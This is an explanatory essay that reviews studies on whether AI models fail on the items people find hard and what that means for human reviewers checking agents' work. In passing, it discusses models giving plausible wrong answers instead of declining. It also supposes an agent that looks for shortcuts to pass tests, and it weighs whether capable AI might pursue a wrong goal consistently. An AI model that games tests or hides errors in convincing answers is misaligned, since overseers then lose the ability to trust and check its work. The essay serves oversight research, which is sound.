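Human-difficulty alignment is the degree to which a model fails more often on items that more people fail. To measure it, researchers can plot each exam question as a point, with the human error rate on the horizontal axis and the model's error rate on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line measures the alignment. If h is the human error rate on an item, m is the model's, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over all items, then:

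slope = sum of (h − h̄)(m − m̄) ÷ sum of (h − h̄)²

The table gives invented error rates for four models on three items.

| | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item | Slope | Share of errors on the hard item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| Model A | 0% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 67% |
| Model B | 40% | 20% | 0% | −0.5 | 0% |
| Model C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 33% |
| Model D | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0.05 | 67% |

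Model A's slope is (−40 × −20 + 0 × 0 + 40 × 20) ÷ (40² + 0² + 40²) = 1,600 ÷ 3,200 = 0.5. Models A, B and C would get the same exam score, but their errors fall in different places. Model D has nearly the same slope as model C, but its errors are as concentrated on the hard item as model A's. A slope near zero can mean that errors are spread evenly or that there are hardly any, so the last column is often more useful to a reviewer than the slope.

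A reviewer can know where the errors are and still miss them. Suppose each model answers each item 100 times, and a reviewer spots a wrong answer as often as people solve the item. That is 90% of the time on the easy item, 50% on the medium one and 10% on the hard one. Models A and B both make 60 errors, but a reviewer who reads everything catches 14 of model A's and 46 of model B's. Alien errors are easier to recognise than errors on hard items, but harder to locate. Knowing that errors follow human difficulty therefore helps most when a team can check the hard parts with something better than ordinary reading, such as a specialist or more tests.

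### Larger models and easy questions in 2024

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) examined this problem. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, says in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that the models' performance did not match people's sense of how hard a task was. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia summarised the findings for Science Media Centre Spain, saying that larger and more extensively trained models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simpler questions. These models also tended to give plausible wrong answers when they could have avoided the question.

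That last finding means hidden errors can become more numerous, not just a larger share of the total. Suppose an early model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, declines 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a later model answers 75 correctly, declines 5 and gets 20 wrong. The later model is much more accurate but gives twice as many wrong answers, and people can easily overlook a plausible wrong answer, unlike a refusal.

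In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert argues that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise incorrect results at different levels of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples from models released too late for the paper, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models' failures still did not match what people find difficult, and the models still attempted tasks beyond their ability. The examples show that such failures persisted, but not how common they were, because anyone who searches for failures will find some. The models are also now about two years old.

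### Eleven years of Korean exam questions

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses data from South Korea's college entrance exam, which hundreds of thousands of students take each year, to measure how hard questions are for people. An education broadcaster publishes the share of students who got each of the harder mathematics questions wrong. Park and colleagues gathered 339 of these questions from 2014 to 2025 and tested a range of models on them, once with an immediate answer and once with extended reasoning before answering.

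| Model | Slope when answering immediately | Slope with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X Seed Omni 8B | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Park and colleagues describe three regimes. Small models that answer immediately fail most questions, whether or not people find them hard. Small models with extended reasoning, and strong models without it, fail roughly in proportion to human difficulty. Strong models with extended reasoning have low error rates that barely rise with human difficulty. Extended reasoning therefore makes a weak model's failures look more human, because the model first becomes able to solve the questions that most people can solve. It makes a strong model's error rate depend less on human difficulty, because the model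 then solves most of the hard questions too.

Some of the published figures don't support this description. The small models' slopes of 0.25 to 0.63 without reasoning are not flat, so their failures followed human difficulty to some extent. The heights of the fitted lines also conflict with the models' scores. Opus 4.5 got 13.3% of the questions right when answering immediately, but its line implies that it got about half of them right. Gemini's line with extended reasoning implies a negative error rate on every question, which is impossible. The slopes are probably a fair guide to the order of the models, but not exact measurements.

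Averaged over all models with extended reasoning, the error rate was 17% on the 148 easy questions (those that up to half of the students got wrong), 30% on the 113 medium questions, and 41% on the 78 hard questions (those that more than three-quarters got wrong). From these figures, the hard questions account for about 35% of the models' errors, although they make up 23% of the exam. Someone who checked only the medium and hard questions would read 56% of the answers and encounter about 73% of the errors. That is better than choosing answers at random, but it misses the roughly 27% of errors that are on the easy questions.

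Students' error rates also explained only 18% of the variation in the models' average accuracy from question to question with extended reasoning, and 27% without it. Most of what made a question hard for the models was therefore different from what made it hard for students.

### Failures caused by too much reasoning

Extended reasoning sometimes led models to get easier questions wrong. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B usually got 11 wrong with extended reasoning but right without it. The same happened on 7 questions for another Qwen model and 4 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

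When GPT-OSS-120B had little room to reason, it correctly answered 4 to a question that 38% of students got wrong. With extended reasoning, it wrote derivations of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and answered 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts. On a question that only 24% of students got wrong, a Korean model used the Lambert W function, which is well beyond school mathematics. These errors look alien, since few students would fail an ordinary question by using such advanced methods. A wrong answer may also look more careful when it comes with a long derivation.

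Such failures occurred on only 2% to 5% of the easier questions. Extended reasoning corrected far more answers than it made wrong, and GPT-5.1's score rose from 8.8% to 93.2%.

Two strong models can differ in whether extended reasoning helps them more on hard questions or easy ones. Park and colleagues designed a score that is positive when reasoning narrows a model's shortfall from human performance more on hard questions than on easy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 24.3 points and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, scored −4.0, though the researchers describe the two models' accuracy as comparable. Across 22 model families, the score correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.34). Because the score measures how much reasoning changes performance, it can't show where a model's remaining errors are. In their introduction, Park and colleagues treat a positive score as a sign that a model fails where people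 fail, but that doesn't follow from the score's definition.

The comparison has other limitations. The students had 100 minutes for the whole paper, so some of their errors on late questions probably came from lack of time, which didn't affect the models. Park and colleagues also turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, though the pattern was much the same on the 136 questions that needed no change. The questions are public, so models may have seen them in training, but GPT-5's accuracy did not drop on the exam held after its training data ended, which makes simple memorisation less likely.

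The exam is also becoming too easy to show whether models fail where people do. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 99.4% of the 339 questions right, which leaves about two errors, too few to tell.

### Dutch word puzzles

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents a harder test, made up of puzzles with three clues that all point to one Dutch word. The clues for "advocaat" are a football coach (Dick Advocaat), a drink similar to eggnog, and a profession (lawyer). Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles and solved 54% on average. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting, including 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people had solved.

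Sol solves puzzles that people can't, but its remaining errors are heavily concentrated among the puzzles that people found hard. The table shows the shares of errors, calculated from van Noord and Voors's figures.

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4o's error rate | Sol's error rate | Share of GPT-4o's errors | Share of Sol's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 68% | 28% | 34% | 53% |
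| One | 47 | 55% | 10% | 29% | 20% |
| Two | 53 | 37% | 7% | 23% | 16% |
| All three | 57 | 22% | 5% | 14% | 12% |

GPT-4o's error rate was 46 points higher on the puzzles that nobody solved than on those that everybody solved. For Sol the gap was 23 points, so a line fitted to error rate against difficulty would be flatter. Yet over half of Sol's errors were on the puzzles that nobody solved, compared with a third of GPT-4o's. On this test, the stronger model's errors were more concentrated where people would expect them. The estimate is rough because Sol made only about 22 errors and three people's answers are a noisy measure of difficulty.

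Sol's wrong answers were also plausible. Van Noord and Voors sorted the 28 answers they had initially marked wrong in one run. Thirteen fitted two of the three clues, three fitted one, and none was unrelated to the clues. Three were acceptable alternatives, and seven were blank because Sol ran out of tokens. The best human solver left 47 of 79 missed puzzles blank. People who were stuck usually left the answer blank, while Sol more often gave one that nearly fitted, which is the pattern Kaltenbrunner described in 2024.

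These puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. Someone who would never think of "advocaat" can see at once that it fits all three clues. A reviewer could therefore catch most of Sol's errors even on puzzles they couldn't solve, which is not true of a complicated patch.

### Abstract puzzles and the kinds of mistake

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes people and models made on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. More than 1,700 people had attempted these puzzles, and they solved about 60% on their first attempt. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81%, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 72%, 51% and 25% at high, medium and low reasoning effort.

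To find the rule behind a wrong answer, LeGris and colleagues started with a short program for the correct rule. They had a language model edit a few lines of it and kept only the edited programs that reproduced the wrong answer. They found such a program for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of model errors, depending on the model.

In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the odd one out, which should turn red. The most common wrong answer came from a rule that turned the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues call this attribute misselection, and it was the most common type of error for both people and models.

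They then trained classifiers to tell from the programs whether a person or a model had made an error. The score is the chance that a classifier, given one random human error and one random model error, correctly picks out the model's, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored 68–77% for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, which did worse than people. They scored 57–63% for the two configurations that did better than people, which was not reliably better than guessing.

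This suggests that the stronger models' errors look more like human ones, but the evidence is limited. Stronger models make fewer errors, so the classifiers had less training data. The comparison also leaves out errors that no small edit could reproduce, which are likely to include the strangest ones. It covers only the 56 puzzles on which people and every configuration made an error.

The models and people also tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with each configuration's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the configurations' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A model can make a human kind of mistake in places where few people would, so a reviewer would recognise the type of error but not know where to look for it.

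At low effort, about 23% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong rules fitted at least one of the examples, including 3% that fitted all of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest configuration, the figures were about 47% and 7%. Someone who checks a wrong rule against a single example would therefore accept it more often when it comes from the stronger model, much as a weak test suite accepts a plausible but wrong patch.

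If these shares hold for all the wrong answers, about 17 of every 100 answers from the weakest configuration were wrong but fitted at least one example, compared with 9 from the strongest. Wrong rules that pass a partial check therefore made up a larger share of the strongest configuration's errors, but there were fewer of them. Laban and colleagues' figures for corrupted documents suggest the same pattern, though the comparison here involves different models and two open-weight systems that are not among today's best.

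### Easy words and misleading sentences

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) provides the clearest example of alien errors. Tuck and Verma tested 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on 58 puzzles from the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters and must use one particular letter in every word. The newspaper publishes how many of 10,000 players found each word.

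Human and model difficulty were modestly correlated, at 0.28 to 0.42. About 91% of players found the word "data", but 94% of the configurations missed it. The models also nearly always missed "loll", "papa" and "acai", which more than 80% of players found. Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour likely-looking letter patterns over unusual ones, but they did not test this explanation.

Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, and the best of them found only 23% of the valid words, so a high miss rate mostly reflects weak models. But a 94% miss rate means only two or three configurations found "data" in a typical puzzle, so most of the nine configurations of Haiku and GPT-5-mini must have missed it. Players could also use hints that give the first two letters of the remaining words, which probably made some words look easier than they are.

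No configuration gave a word that used a forbidden letter. A reviewer would have to play the game to notice the missing words.

Other evidence shows models struggling with sentences that people also misread. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and 31 models on seven types of sentence that readers often misunderstand. One example is the garden-path sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which many people take to mean that the man hunted the deer. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 correctly answered 46.8% of the questions about garden-path sentences and 93.7% of those about the other difficult structures, compared with 26% and 32% for people. For larger models, the order of difficulty of the seven types was closer to the order for people, with a correlation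 of up to 0.93, although seven types is a small sample.

People saw each sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer, so a reviewer with the text in front of them would do better. GPT-5 also did much better with more reasoning. Still, an ambiguous sentence in a specification could mislead the agent that writes the code and the person who reviews it in the same way, and the reviewer would then have no reason to question the agent's mistake.

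### Consistent and random errors

In all of these tests, a model can fail an item in one run and solve it in the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors accordingly:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all of its mistakes are inconsistent. They wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The distinction also matters to a reviewer deciding whether to run an agent twice.

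Hägele and colleagues scored each run on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by which tests the agent's code passed. If a test passes in a share p of runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a new run would pass a test that an earlier run failed.

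Suppose the agent passes test X in 80% of runs and never passes test Y. The total error is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and the total variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16/1.2, or about 13%. If a run fails X, a second run will pass it four times out of five. Someone without test X can compare how the two programs behave and see that at least one is wrong. If both programs fail Y in the same way, comparing them won't reveal that failure.

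Comparing repeated runs can catch most random errors. Suppose a model gives a wrong number in 10% of answers at random, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of five numbers. Two runs will give the same wrong number only 0.2% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 5) and will disagree about 19% of the time. A reviewer who reads only the disagreements would see 98% of the first run's errors. If the model instead gets the same 10% of questions wrong every time, with the same wrong number for each question, the two runs will always agree and the reviewer will see none of the errors.

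Pass-or-fail scores make some errors look more consistent than they are. GPT-OSS-120B failed all five times on the exam question whose answer is 4, but it gave two different wrong answers, so comparing the attempts would have exposed the problem. Comparing answers from different models, rather than repeated runs of one model, helps less than one might hope because strong models tend to make similar mistakes.

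### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question. The tests included science, general knowledge and safety questions, as well as SWE-bench. Errors were more random on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same task. Runs longer than a model's median for that task were more inconsistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate. This is relevant to agents because their tasks often take many steps. If the pattern holds for newer models, comparing two runs of a long task would expose more errors than comparing two runs of a short one.

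Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general knowledge questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, those errors became more random or stayed about the same, but Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

These findings partly follow from how error-incoherence is calculated. On a test that a small model never passes, error-incoherence is 0. If a larger model passes it 30% of the time, error-incoherence rises to 0.3 just because the model sometimes succeeds. On easy questions, a larger model tends to eliminate its occasional slips first, leaving the questions it always gets wrong. The results are still useful to a reviewer, who cares whether a rerun would reveal an error, whatever the reason.

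These results are less useful as evidence about goals. An agent that always looks for a shortcut to passing the tests may find one in some runs and not in others, so its scores would vary even though its goal stays the same. Variation in test results is therefore not enough to support Hägele and colleagues' conclusion that capable AI is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The conclusion also extrapolates a long way from Sonnet 4 and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

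The result on easy questions is the most worrying for a reviewer. Hägele and colleagues' data suggest that as models get larger, the few errors they still make on easy questions become more consistent from run to run. Such errors are the hardest to find, because the reviewer has no reason to check an easy step and a second run won't reveal the mistake. However, Hägele and colleagues had no data on how people did on the questions. They grouped them by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned, so the questions they counted as easy may not be easy for a person.

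### From test questions to agents' work

The tests give some support to both views. In the Korean exam, the Dutch puzzles and the Spelling Bee, models fail more often on items that people find hard, and the Dutch results suggest that this pattern may be stronger in the newest models. But a sizeable minority of errors are on items that most people get right, and there is no sign in the exam or the puzzles that this minority is disappearing.

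That minority matters more in an agent's work than in an exam, because most of the steps in a real task are easy. Suppose a task has 95 easy steps and 5 hard ones, and the agent is six times as likely to fail on a hard step, which is roughly the ratio of Sol's failure rate on puzzles that nobody solved to its rate on puzzles that everybody solved. The easy steps would then account for 95 ÷ (95 + 5 × 6), or 76%, of the errors. The hard steps would still be the best place to start a review, because a reviewer who checked only those would encounter 24% of the errors in 5% of the steps.

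Exam questions also have one correct answer and take a person a few minutes, whereas an agent has to find out what the task requires, keep track of many files and decide when it has finished. The Dutch puzzles give a model everything it needs in three short clues, so tests like these can't reveal the errors agents make because they lack context.

People would probably have made or missed some of the errors described in earlier sections too. Many programmers would forget that an index can be an empty tuple, and people approved Moonwell's wrong price. The damage that Laban and colleagues found in documents seems more alien. A bookkeeper who splits a set of accounts into separate files may misfile an entry, but is unlikely to alter the amounts in many others or lose a quarter of the content, because people find copying numbers easy.

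These are only impressions, because nobody has measured how often people fail at each step of an agent's task. Researchers could get a rough measure without running an exam. Reviewers would first mark the lines of a patch that they expect to be difficult, then look for errors, and stronger tests or later bug reports would show where the errors were. If the marked lines made up 20% of the patch and contained 60% of the errors, human difficulty would be a useful guide, but if they contained only 20%, it would be no better than picking lines at random. Comparing patches from an older and a newer model on the same tasks would show whether the guide is getting better or worse.
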